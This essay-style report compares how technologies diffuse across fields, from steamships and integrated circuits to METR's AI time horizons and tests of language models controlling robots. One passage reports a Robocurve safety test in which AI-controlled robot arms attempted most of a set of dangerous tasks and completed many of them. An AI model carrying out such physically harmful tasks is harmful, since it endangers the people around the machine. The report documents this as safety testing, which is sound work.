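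Steamships also depended on the sailing ships they were replacing. *The Collier Problem* cites an estimate that the P&O line needed 170 sailing ships to carry coal to the stations where its 50 steamers refuelled. Sailing ships were also improving, and Rosenberg reports that labour-saving machinery cut their crews by two-thirds between 1850 and 1880. Conventional robots and human workers could likewise remain competitive with AI-controlled machines if they become cheaper or more productive.

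A well-informed observer in 1800 could have used coal consumption to predict that steam power would reach mills before ocean-going ships. The same observer would probably have misjudged where railways would fall in that order, because they depended on a lighter engine. A similar prediction for AI would have to identify what each machine still lacks. A warehouse robot may need a better grip, while a drone may need a model small enough to run on its battery.

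### When defence and space came first

Defence and space used the integrated circuit before offices and homes did, contrary to the sequence claim, which puts them last. An integrated circuit combines several transistors and their connections on one piece of silicon. Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce at Fairchild Semiconductor developed it in 1958 and 1959. Early circuits were expensive, so engineers used them in missiles and spacecraft, where small size and low power consumption mattered most.

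Apollo's guidance computer programme needed 200,000 of Fairchild's circuits, according to the Computer History Museum's *ICs Rocket to Success*. In 1962 Texas Instruments won a contract to design circuits for the guidance system of the Minuteman II nuclear missile, which overtook Apollo as the largest buyer in about 1965, as the Computer History Museum records elsewhere. History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit* gives total shipments and the US government's share of them, drawing on work by the economist Richard Nelson:

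| Year | Total shipments ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 37% |

Government purchases of integrated circuits kept rising, from $4 million to $115 million, but the government's share fell because other buyers' purchases grew from nothing to $197 million in six years. Scientific Data Systems shipped the first commercial computer with integrated circuits in 1964, and IBM followed in 1969. One simple Fairchild circuit cost 99 cents by November 1965, according to Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965). Pocket calculators brought integrated circuits to a mass market in the early 1970s.

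Defence and space programmes bought the circuits first because they could afford them. Saving weight in a missile's guidance system allows more range or a heavier warhead, so a circuit could be worth its price there long before it was in an office. Large orders then gave manufacturers the volume to cut costs and evidence that the circuits were reliable. The purchase shares show who bought first, but not how much later the civilian market would have developed without the government.

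Satellite navigation also spread from military to civilian use. The US Navy's Transit system entered service in 1964 to give missile submarines their position, and civilian ships gained access in 1967. The first satellite of its successor, the Global Positioning System (GPS), went into orbit in 1978, and the system reached full operation in 1995. A private company would have struggled to build either system gradually, because a navigation service is of little use until several satellites are in orbit.

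Government policy also affected the order in which GPS spread. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal to an accuracy of about 100 metres until May 2000, when President Bill Clinton ended the practice and accuracy improved to about 20 metres or better. Drivers could then rely on it to tell one street from the next. Equipment also passed from civilian to military users. During the 1991 Gulf War, American forces were so short of military receivers that they bought thousands of commercial ones.

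Integrated circuits and GPS show that defence and space can be early users of a technology, but in neither case did they rely much on earlier progress in another industry, as the sequence claim requires. Apollo's engineers didn't wait for office computers to improve and then adapt them. If armed forces today use AI models that companies developed for office work, they do depend on progress that someone else pays for.

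### Money, organisation and skills

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz explains an armed force's adoption of a new technology by its financial cost and by how far the force has to reorganise. The cost is lower if civilian industry already makes much of what the force needs. Reorganising can mean changing whom the force promotes and what it regards as its main job, so a force that can afford a technology may still not adopt it. Horowitz expects innovations that are costly and require major reorganisation to spread slowly and to few countries.

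One of his cases is the aircraft carrier. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS Argus, in 1918, but between the wars the Royal Navy mostly used carriers to support its battleships. The American and Japanese navies worked out how to use them as the main striking force, which took years of exercises and gave naval aviators much more influence. Few other countries could both afford the ships and reorganize their navies around them. By the same reasoning, a cheap drone that fits into existing infantry units should spread faster than an aircraft that replaces pilots, even if their software is equally good.

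A weakness of the theory is that nobody can directly measure an organisation's readiness for change. Horowitz uses indicators such as its age and willingness to experiment, so people can disagree about how ready a particular navy is. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli also argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that modern weapons are so complex that a rich and determined country can still fail to copy them, because much of the know-how stays with the engineers and firms that built the originals. If they are right, the theory needs technical skill as a third factor, alongside money and organisation.

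Skills are central to the work of another political scientist, Jeffrey Ding. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain economic power more by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries than by inventing it or dominating the newest industry. One of his cases is how the United States overtook Britain economically in the late nineteenth century. Germany led in chemicals and British engineers had pioneered many machine tools, but American firms used such tools in more of the economy. Ding attributes this largely to a broad supply of mechanical engineers with ordinary, practical training.

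A British report from 1855, which Rosenberg quotes in his study of machine tools, supports part of this account. The visiting engineers judged American general-purpose machinery to be behind Britain's, but admired the use of specialised machines "in almost all branches of industry". The British government later bought American machines for making gunstocks. So British manufacturers could obtain the technology, but they used it less widely than American manufacturers did.

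Ding's evidence is less conclusive about cause. He compares three industrial revolutions, too few to separate the effect of widespread adoption from a country's other advantages. The United States also had a huge home market, and the economic historian Gavin Wright showed in 1990 that its manufactured exports relied heavily on abundant minerals, which had little to do with engineering education. Still, Ding's distinction matters for the sequence claim, because the country with the best AI models may not be the one that uses AI in the most machines. This happened with the first industrial robots, which Americans invented but Japanese factories adopted most widely.

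### Why a sequence is easier to see afterwards

These cases suggest that techniques spread in a predictable order when each later use needs further improvement in the same measure, as longer sea routes needed better fuel economy. A buyer with an unusually valuable use can adopt a technique earlier, as the missile programmes did. The order doesn't hold when uses depend on different improvements, or when one needs a second invention that doesn't exist yet.

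Lasers transformed telephone transmission only after other engineers had developed glass fibre clear enough to carry the light over long distances. Rosenberg's *Uncertainty and Technological Change* recounts that lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, at first refused to patent the laser because light waves had never mattered in communications. Forecasting where telephones would fall among the laser's future uses would have required forecasting progress in glass as well.

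Experts can identify the quantity that matters and still estimate it badly. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged the gas turbine impractical for aircraft because it would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with slightly more than 1 pound for existing engines. Within a year British engineers were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower, which meant the committee's estimate was nearly 40 times too high.

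Historians know which uses succeeded, so they can easily arrange them in a line, and with enough industries to choose from, they can find examples for almost any sequence. The familiar list of guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars leaves out clocks, typewriters and locomotives, which are part of the same history. Brown and Sharpe, which also made hair clippers, reversed the usual order by making sewing machines before tools for rifles.

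The sequence claim is specific enough to test. Its five fields can come in 120 orders, so a correct forecast would be impressive if every order were equally likely. But the forecast loses most of its value if its supporters can choose the milestones afterwards. If they could count the first demonstration, the first regular service or wide use separately for each field, they would have 243 combinations. Defence also overlaps with drones and space. A military reconnaissance satellite, for example, belongs to both defence and space. A fair test has to settle in advance which field each machine belongs to and use the same milestone for all five.

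## How fast software agents and physical systems have improved

Comparing progress in software with progress in machines requires a measure that suits both. The closest candidate is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced it for software in March 2025 and applied it to other fields, including driving, that July.

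Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed experts on software and research tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. They then fitted a curve to each model's results, which has this form:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t)))

P is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon (the task length at which P is 50 per cent), and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's tasks β averages roughly 0.6, so a model with a one-hour horizon should complete about 65 per cent of half-hour tasks and 35 per cent of two-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can manage, and agents typically finish several times faster than the people METR timed.

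### Software horizons since 2023

In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks. The first four rows below come from that release, and the last comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
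| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so its current values for the first four models may differ somewhat.

METR estimates that the best horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. The estimate falls to 131 days if the series starts in 2023 and to 89 days if it starts in 2024. These figures also depend on the choice of tasks. On the older set of 170 tasks, the estimates were 165 days from 2023 and 109 days from 2024.

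By May 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the newest models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and showed that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Both figures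 are third-hand, but the doubling time is in line with METR's earlier estimates.

### How far to trust the horizons

The longest horizons are the least certain. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones available. Of the 228 tasks in the January set, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and used estimates for the other 26.

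Equal percentage increases in time horizon don't always mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed this range between March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, and December 2024, when OpenAI released o1, which had a horizon of about 40 minutes. The small difference in difficulty between these tasks probably explains some of the growth in that period, but it can't explain the growth since then.

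The tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of differences from real tasks. A computer scores every answer, no task involves other agents, and few tasks limit resources or penalize mistakes. A delivery robot must handle pedestrians and a limited battery, and it can break something if it makes a mistake. Witkin concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace workers. He is right that the horizons don't translate into hours of ordinary work, but they are still good evidence of fast progress on well-specified software tasks.

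METR's November update included tasks that need more judgment. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America links the weakness to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a score. This method is hard to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. Many robot tasks have a clear result, such as whether a glass is on the rack. But each attempt on a real robot takes time and might break the glass, so training is slower and more expensive than it is for code.

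### Real work inside the laboratories

Use of AI is most likely to keep pace with capability at AI companies, which get the newest models first and employ people who know how to use them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's own estimates of how often agents completed research tasks unaided. The success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

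With β at 0.6, those gains amount to about two doublings of the time horizon in seven months, which is close to the rate in METR's tests. The horizon itself is much shorter, though. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed most tasks of four to eight hours, whereas METR's corrected estimate of the 50 per cent horizon for Opus 4.6, released in February, was 12 hours. Success also varied widely by job, with OpenAI reporting rates of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

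The gap is wider at a higher success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on real tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's tests are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR timed people who were new to each task. Naam notes that a specialist may work up to ten times faster, but even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times.

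Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. This is compatible with the rapid gains on longer tasks, because an agent can get better at difficult jobs while still failing one short job in five, for instance by misreading a simple request. Those failures matter more than the gains on difficult jobs when a machine has to work unattended.

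Use of agents is uneven even among OpenAI's researchers. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, up 62 per cent in a month. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, nearly ten times as much, and that figure had more than doubled.

At Anthropic, gains in individual productivity have so far produced much smaller gains for the company. After an 11-week investigation, METR found that staff with access to the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Scores on Anthropic's index of model capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI. The two numbers measure different things,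 and people often misjudge their own productivity, but a gap that large suggests that much of the time saved doesn't lead to faster progress. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### METR's comparison across fields

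In July 2025 METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the measure beyond its own software tasks. METR used published scores on nine benchmarks and estimated how long a person would need for each task. Where the scores were broken down by task or level of difficulty, it estimated both h and β. Where only an overall score was available, it assumed that β was 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that score. On METR's own tasks, the results of this shortcut were within a factor of two of the full method's, and usually within 25 per cent.

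Some of the human times were rough. For one set of competition maths problems, METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. For a set of coding problems, he used the times he remembered from preparing for job interviews.

On software, maths and science questions, models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. METR's original software result was therefore typical of this group.

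Computer use, in which an agent navigates websites or operates a computer through its screen, had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than the first group's. These horizons were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. The paper on OSWorld, one of the benchmarks, examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75 per cent of them. The agents often had a sound plan but clicked in the wrong place. A robot has a similar problem when it correctly plans where to put a glass but fails to grip it properly.

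Driving improved much more slowly than computer use. The horizon of Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), grew by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one doubling every 20 months. At that rate, a horizon grows about 3.5-fold in three years, compared with 512-fold for one that doubles every four months. On these figures, driving was falling further behind software instead of following it at a steady distance, which counts against the idea that lags are shrinking.

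### Why the driving figure is not like for like

METR's driving data came from FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with records from two phone apps. METR used the distance between disengagements, the moments when the driver takes over from the system. It converted miles to minutes by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, and gave both kinds of road equal weight. It counted an hour without a disengagement as success on an hour-long task.

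If disengagements happen at a constant rate, k minutes apart on average, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). That chance falls to 50 per cent when t is about 0.69k (k times the natural logarithm of 2). A car that averages 100 minutes between disengagements therefore has a horizon of about 69 minutes.

The owners who supplied these records chose when to switch the system on, and METR points out that they may have used it only where they expected it to work. If they tried harder roads as it improved, the records would also understate its progress. METR considers it a bigger problem that Tesla was probably far behind Waymo, which operates driverless cars but doesn't publish the data needed for the calculation. The figure describes one company's product, while the software trend follows the best model from any company.

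A long drive also differs from a long programming task because much of a long motorway journey splits into independent parts. For the same reason, METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task. The cars were on public roads, while the software agents were working on benchmarks, which METR expects to be easier than real work in the same field.

The difference in units doesn't explain why the driving horizon has grown slowly, however. Doubling the driving horizon halves failures per mile, and doubling a software horizon cuts the odds of failing a given task by nearly as much, 45 per cent if β is 0.6. If its horizon doubles every four months, a software agent's odds of failure fall in a year to about a sixth of their starting level, whereas the car's failure rate falls only to about two-thirds.

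The evidence suggests that Tesla's system improved much more slowly than software agents, but it can't show how fast self-driving systems in general improved. METR's page of current time horizons, last updated in May 2026, still used the 2025 comparison for fields outside software.

### Reliability in the physical world

A 50 per cent success rate is of little use for most physical work, and the horizon shrinks sharply as the required rate rises. In the driving formula, the horizon at 99 per cent is only 0.01k, so a car with a 69-minute horizon at 50 per cent has a horizon of about one minute at 99 per cent. The horizon shrinks even more on METR's software curve. With β at 0.6, a 16-hour horizon at 50 per cent would be less than five minutes at 99 per cent.

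Nobody has measured the 99 per cent horizon directly. METR (2026) estimated that this would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with faults in fewer than 1 per cent of them. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at much the same pace, since those at 50 and 80 per cent have done so. Individual models can depart from this pattern. On the older tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 set a record of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success, but its horizon at 80 per cent was only 27 minutes, about the same as earlier models (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus objects that a graph based on 50 per cent success doesn't address reliability at all (Marcus, *Misplaced panic over AI progress*). His objection is stronger for robots than for programming, where a person or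 a test can catch a bad answer before anyone uses it.

Small error rates add up over a long job. If a robot completes each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, it will finish a 100-step job without an error only 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100). To finish 99 per cent of such jobs, it would need to cut its errors from one in 100 steps to one in 10,000. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the robot can't recover from them, so a robot that notices a poor grip and tries again will do better.

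Software agents can often retry a failed task easily. Seven attempts would give an agent that succeeds half the time a 99 per cent chance of success if each attempt were independent and a test reliably identified a correct answer. In practice the attempts aren't independent. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so retrying could have raised its success rate to about two-thirds at most.

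A robot has fewer chances to retry than a software agent. If it drops and breaks a glass, the pieces make the next attempt harder, and a driverless car can't undo a collision. Better planning by a frontier model would help a robot avoid some of these mistakes, but the robot's makers would still have to show that the rest are rare enough.

### The missing trend for robots

Time horizons may not suit robots well even if someone collects the data. They work only when tasks that take people longer are also harder for the machine. METR found that this relationship was weak for questions about videos: Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 82 per cent on clips under two minutes and 67 per cent on videos of half an hour to an hour. The relationship could fail entirely for physical skills. Catching a falling glass takes a person less than a second but may be hard for a robot, while moving identical boxes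 for an hour may be easy for it.

METR's data for the comparison included scores from RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. METR used the length of the demonstrations supplied with 18 of the tasks as the human times. It reported no growth rate for RLBench in its discussion of the results, and it listed RLBench among the benchmarks for which it still wanted scores on individual tasks. These data are too limited to fit a trend for robot arms, let alone for robots in real kitchens or warehouses.

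A useful series of tests would run the best available policy each year on the same jobs and the same robot, with some objects that the policy's developers had never seen. It would also need to record every time a person stepped in. To separate better AI from better hardware, the testers could run each new policy on both the original robot and the latest one.

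## Experiments in which general-purpose models control robots

In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested whether better AI models are better at controlling robots by giving different language models the same robot and tasks. Newer models usually did better, but how researchers connected a model to the robot often mattered as much as which model they used.

### Four ways to connect a language model to a robot

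The idea is older than ChatGPT. In April 2022, researchers at Google released SayCan, which used a language model to break a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps such as fetching a rag, as Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* recounts. Other connections give the language model more control over the robot's movements. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, compared four:

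| Connection | What the language model produces | What controls the robot between its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | A force or movement for each step | Nothing, or a simple program that carries out the last command |
| Written code | A program that turns sensor readings into movements | That program |
| Training a policy | A scoring rule, a neural network and a training schedule | The newly trained policy |
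| Supervising a policy | Commands such as "turn left", or corrections to the policy's proposed movements | The existing policy |

When a language model controls a robot directly, the robot needs a new answer from the model for every movement. In most other arrangements, a smaller program makes the fast corrections.

### Anthropic's comparison of twelve models

In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic published the work by Berman and colleagues, who tested twelve models from five developers on machines that were increasingly hard to control. The simplest were simulated toys: a pendulum to balance, a hopping robot, and a pinball-like game called TwinFlipper, which they invented so that no model could have seen it in training. The harder machines were simulated versions of three commercial robots: the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 12 powered joints; the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29;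 and the Franka Panda, an arm with seven. They also ran a few informal tests on a real Go2.

The overall score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. The robots, tasks and prompts stayed the same, so the rise is good evidence of coupling. The score averages very different tasks, so 0.389 doesn't mean that Mythos Preview completed 39 per cent of them.

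Results were worst for the humanoid, which no model ever got to stand up from a collapsed position. The four-legged robot was easier, and programs written by Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview kept it balanced for nearly two seconds, which Berman and colleagues considered long enough to show stable balance. But Opus 4.6 never got the robot to its feet when it started in random positions, including on its back.

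Most of these results come from 35 attempts per model and task, which is enough to show a broad trend but not to rule out rare successes. A model that fails all 35 attempts could still have a true success rate of about 8 per cent.

On the pendulum and TwinFlipper, most newer models did hardly better than older ones on the first attempt. They did better on later attempts by changing their approach after a failure. In a simulator, each new attempt starts with an undamaged robot, so these gains may be less useful on a real machine that breaks when it falls.

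### The control-speed gap

Keeping a legged robot upright by direct control takes roughly 83 commands a second. Without extra reasoning, current models produce only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is about 200 to 400 times too slow. With high reasoning settings, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds per answer, which is about 1,200 to 5,000 times too slow.

Berman and colleagues avoided the problem by pausing the simulator while each model produced its next command, so a falling robot hung in mid-air until the command arrived. The direct-control scores for legged robots therefore show what these models might do if they were hundreds of times faster, and are little evidence of what they can do with a real robot today.

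The models failed to stand the humanoid up even when the simulator waited for them, so speed isn't the only obstacle. Longer reasoning rarely helped. One exception was Mythos Preview, whose score on a set of navigation tasks rose from 40 out of 100 at a low reasoning setting to 54 at the highest.

In the navigation tasks, models sent speed and turning commands to an existing walking policy, which controlled the legs, and received a camera image from time to time. They could complete simple routes but lost track of where the robot was on harder ones. On the real Go2, no model completed one loop of an office corridor. Grok 4.1 Fast steered the robot towards a table's reflection in a glass door until somebody stopped it.

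### Moving objects and correcting a robot policy

In the arm tests, Berman and colleagues left the simulator running while the model chose each command, because a fixed arm doesn't fall over while it waits. After each movement, the model received images and the gripper's force-sensor readings, then chose the gripper's next movement. Each model had 200 attempts at kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. Mythos Preview had the highest success rate, completing 11 attempts (5.5 per cent), while many models completed none. Opus 4.6 reached, touched and grasped the right object much more often than Opus 4, but usually failed later in the task.

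One extra tool was a cursor that a model could place on the gripper's camera image to find out what was at that point and how far away it was. It raised Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks from 6 to 32 per cent. A compass reading also improved navigation, though by less. Neither improvement required a better model, so a rising score over several years could partly reflect better tools.

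Better vision seems to be one way general progress reaches robots. When Berman and colleagues replaced the camera images with written descriptions, older Claude models improved, while Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did slightly worse. Evidently, the descriptions left out information that the newer models could get from the images.

The last set of arm tests paired each language model with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model (VLA). MolmoAct proposed every movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. Success rates were far higher than under direct control, but every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone on the standard tasks, which were familiar to MolmoAct. Mythos Preview did worse here than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because it overrode good proposals too often.

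On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete by itself, several language models now helped, but only Mythos Preview solved a significant portion of the tasks. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 accepted MolmoAct's proposals about as often as before, even though the proposals were now bad. Each model had only 36 attempts on these tasks, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The value of supervision therefore depends on how often a robot faces unfamiliar jobs. Suppose supervision lowers success by 10 percentage points on familiar jobs and raises it by 20 points on unfamiliar ones. It then raises overall success only if more than a third of the jobs are unfamiliar. A factory that repeats one job all day would be better off without it, while a home robot might benefit.

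### Setting up an unfamiliar robot

An AI model can also help before a robot does any work, by writing the software that connects the robot to a computer. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a one-day experiment in August 2025 in which eight of the company's researchers, none of them a robotics expert, had to program robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. Four could use Claude, and the other four could use only the internet.

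The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its main advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. The other team believed some wrong information online, gave up on the easiest method and had not connected by lunch. The organisers eventually gave it a hint. But the other team was faster at writing its control program and working out how to track the robot's position.

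By June 2026, most of this work no longer required people. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports a second phase in which Opus 4.7 worked alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes, and the team without it 361 minutes. In 2025, Opus 4.1, then Anthropic's best model, could not even connect to the robot on its own.

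Opus 4.7 still could not get the robot to fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control to bring it back. A researcher with more robotics experience than the original teams successfully programmed the robot to fetch. The comparison in minutes therefore shows how much faster Opus 4.7 was than novices, and a specialist would probably have narrowed the gap.

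Ilie and colleagues say the improvement came from general progress rather than a concerted effort to make Claude better at robotics. If so, this is evidence of coupling in the engineering part of the adaptation lag. Three trials on one type of robot, run by the company that makes the model, can't establish how much time AI would save a factory. The tasks also left out the hardest engineering, such as developing a policy to control the legs.

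### Models that write robot code

CaP-X, a research project in which AI models control robots by writing code, tested more than a dozen models on over a hundred tasks. Its project page, *LMs Can Zero-Shot on Robotics Tasks*, reports that the best frontier models averaged more than 30 per cent success without training for those tasks, but trailed people by 56 percentage points.

On 30 tasks with altered object positions or instructions, the project's coding agent succeeded 18 per cent of the time. The best VLA in the comparison, π0.5, succeeded 13 per cent of the time, and two other VLAs failed every time. The coding agent's success rate is still too low for almost any job.

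All models did better when the researchers gave them ready-made commands for picking up and placing objects than when the models had to build each movement from basic instructions, and weaker models gained the most. A robot maker can therefore depend less on frontier models by supplying better commands, which would also make a new model release less valuable to it.

Training on robot tasks can also improve a model's performance. CaP-X took a small coding model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and rewarded it for success in simulation. After 50 rounds, its success rate rose from 20 to 72 per cent. On a real Franka arm, it lifted a cube 84 per cent of the time and stacked cubes 76 per cent of the time. These tasks are simple, but the results show that a small model with suitable training can be useful.

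*Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (January 2026) examines whether general-purpose agents can match systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics without robotics-specific training. It notes that each new system of this kind rebuilds its own agent infrastructure. That makes results hard to compare, because the surrounding software can change a score even if the model is the same.

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, published the clearest independent comparison on 25 November 2026. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, describes how nine models wrote code to control a simulated Unitree G1 while a separate program kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs on each of ten household and industrial tasks and was then tested in unfamiliar scenes. Scores are out of 100 and include partial credit for unfinished tasks.

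Claude Fable 5.1 scored 29.1 and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 57.5. GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0. Changing only the model therefore made a large difference, which is stronger evidence for coupling than Anthropic's tests of its own products. However, the developers may have begun training their newer models on robot tasks, in which case some of the gain would come from that training and not from general progress.

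Grasping remained difficult even for better models. All nine models got full marks for moving through a warehouse, but none put any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes in the rack. Every time a model succeeded in moving a box to a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate test, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once despite a warning that it was fragile.

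### Tests on real robots

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, used a robot vacuum cleaner for its Butter-Bench test, in which the robot had to find a packet of butter in an office and deliver it to the right person. The task required almost no dexterity, but the best model succeeded only 40 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Stressed-out AI-powered robot vacuum cleaner goes into meltdown*. In one run, the robot failed to dock with its charger, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced a stream of jokes and mock error messages instead of fixing the problem.

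By September 2026, frontier models could do more with real robot arms. Robocurve, a two-person start-up that tests robots, announced on its Y Combinator page that Claude Fable 5 could do simple tasks and sometimes beat MolmoAct2, the successor to MolmoAct. Robocurve gave no success rates but promised full results later.

Robocurve published a safety test of newer models on 18 September. The models received camera images and answered with positions for a pair of robot arms that cost $2,999 each. The tasks were dangerous ones that a safe robot should refuse, but the models attempted most of them. GPT-6 Astra completed 60 of the 97 tasks it attempted, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 34 of 80, and MolmoAct2 completed 6 of 71, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*. Overheating arms ended 25 of the 300 trials.

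Astra's 62 per cent success rate and the 5.5 per cent that Mythos Preview achieved in Anthropic's simulated kitchen don't give a rate of progress, because the tasks and equipment were different. MolmoAct2 is also a poor representative of specialised robot models in general. It had completed none of 100 trials on another Robocurve test eight days earlier.

Astra briefly beat specialised models to first place on RoboDojo, an academic benchmark with 42 simulated tasks. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that Astra did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. It struggled with precise movements, such as putting tubes into a rack, where the best specialised models were stronger. Another model could have ranked first if the benchmark had included a few more precision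 tasks.

Astra surprised roboticists because it could specify where the gripper should go, whereas earlier language models had mostly given high-level instructions. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Understanding Robots that Astra had "kind of shocked people" but was not very useful yet. It still paused for seconds between movements.

Better control software can recover some of that time. Robocurve gave Astra tools for adjusting the arms' speed and sending several commands at once, then had it stand three bottles upright. Laurente-Ticong reports the results:

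| | Original controls | Modified controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average AI cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

Both conditions used the same model. With only ten attempts in each, chance could explain part of the difference in success. If the controls made no difference, all five failures would still fall in the same group about 3 per cent of the time. The savings in time and money are harder to attribute to chance. Even the lower cost works out at roughly $190 an hour, far more than most people earn for moving bottles.

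### Weak coupling now, a possible jump later

Amelia Michael argued in August 2026 that progress in frontier models rarely leads directly to better robots. Most robotics laboratories are trying to scale up their own models with their own data. Many of their policies contain a model that processes images and text, but it is often small. The one in Helix, from the humanoid maker Figure, has 7 billion parameters. Once such a model can reliably identify the objects on a table, a more capable replacement won't necessarily help the robot pick them up.

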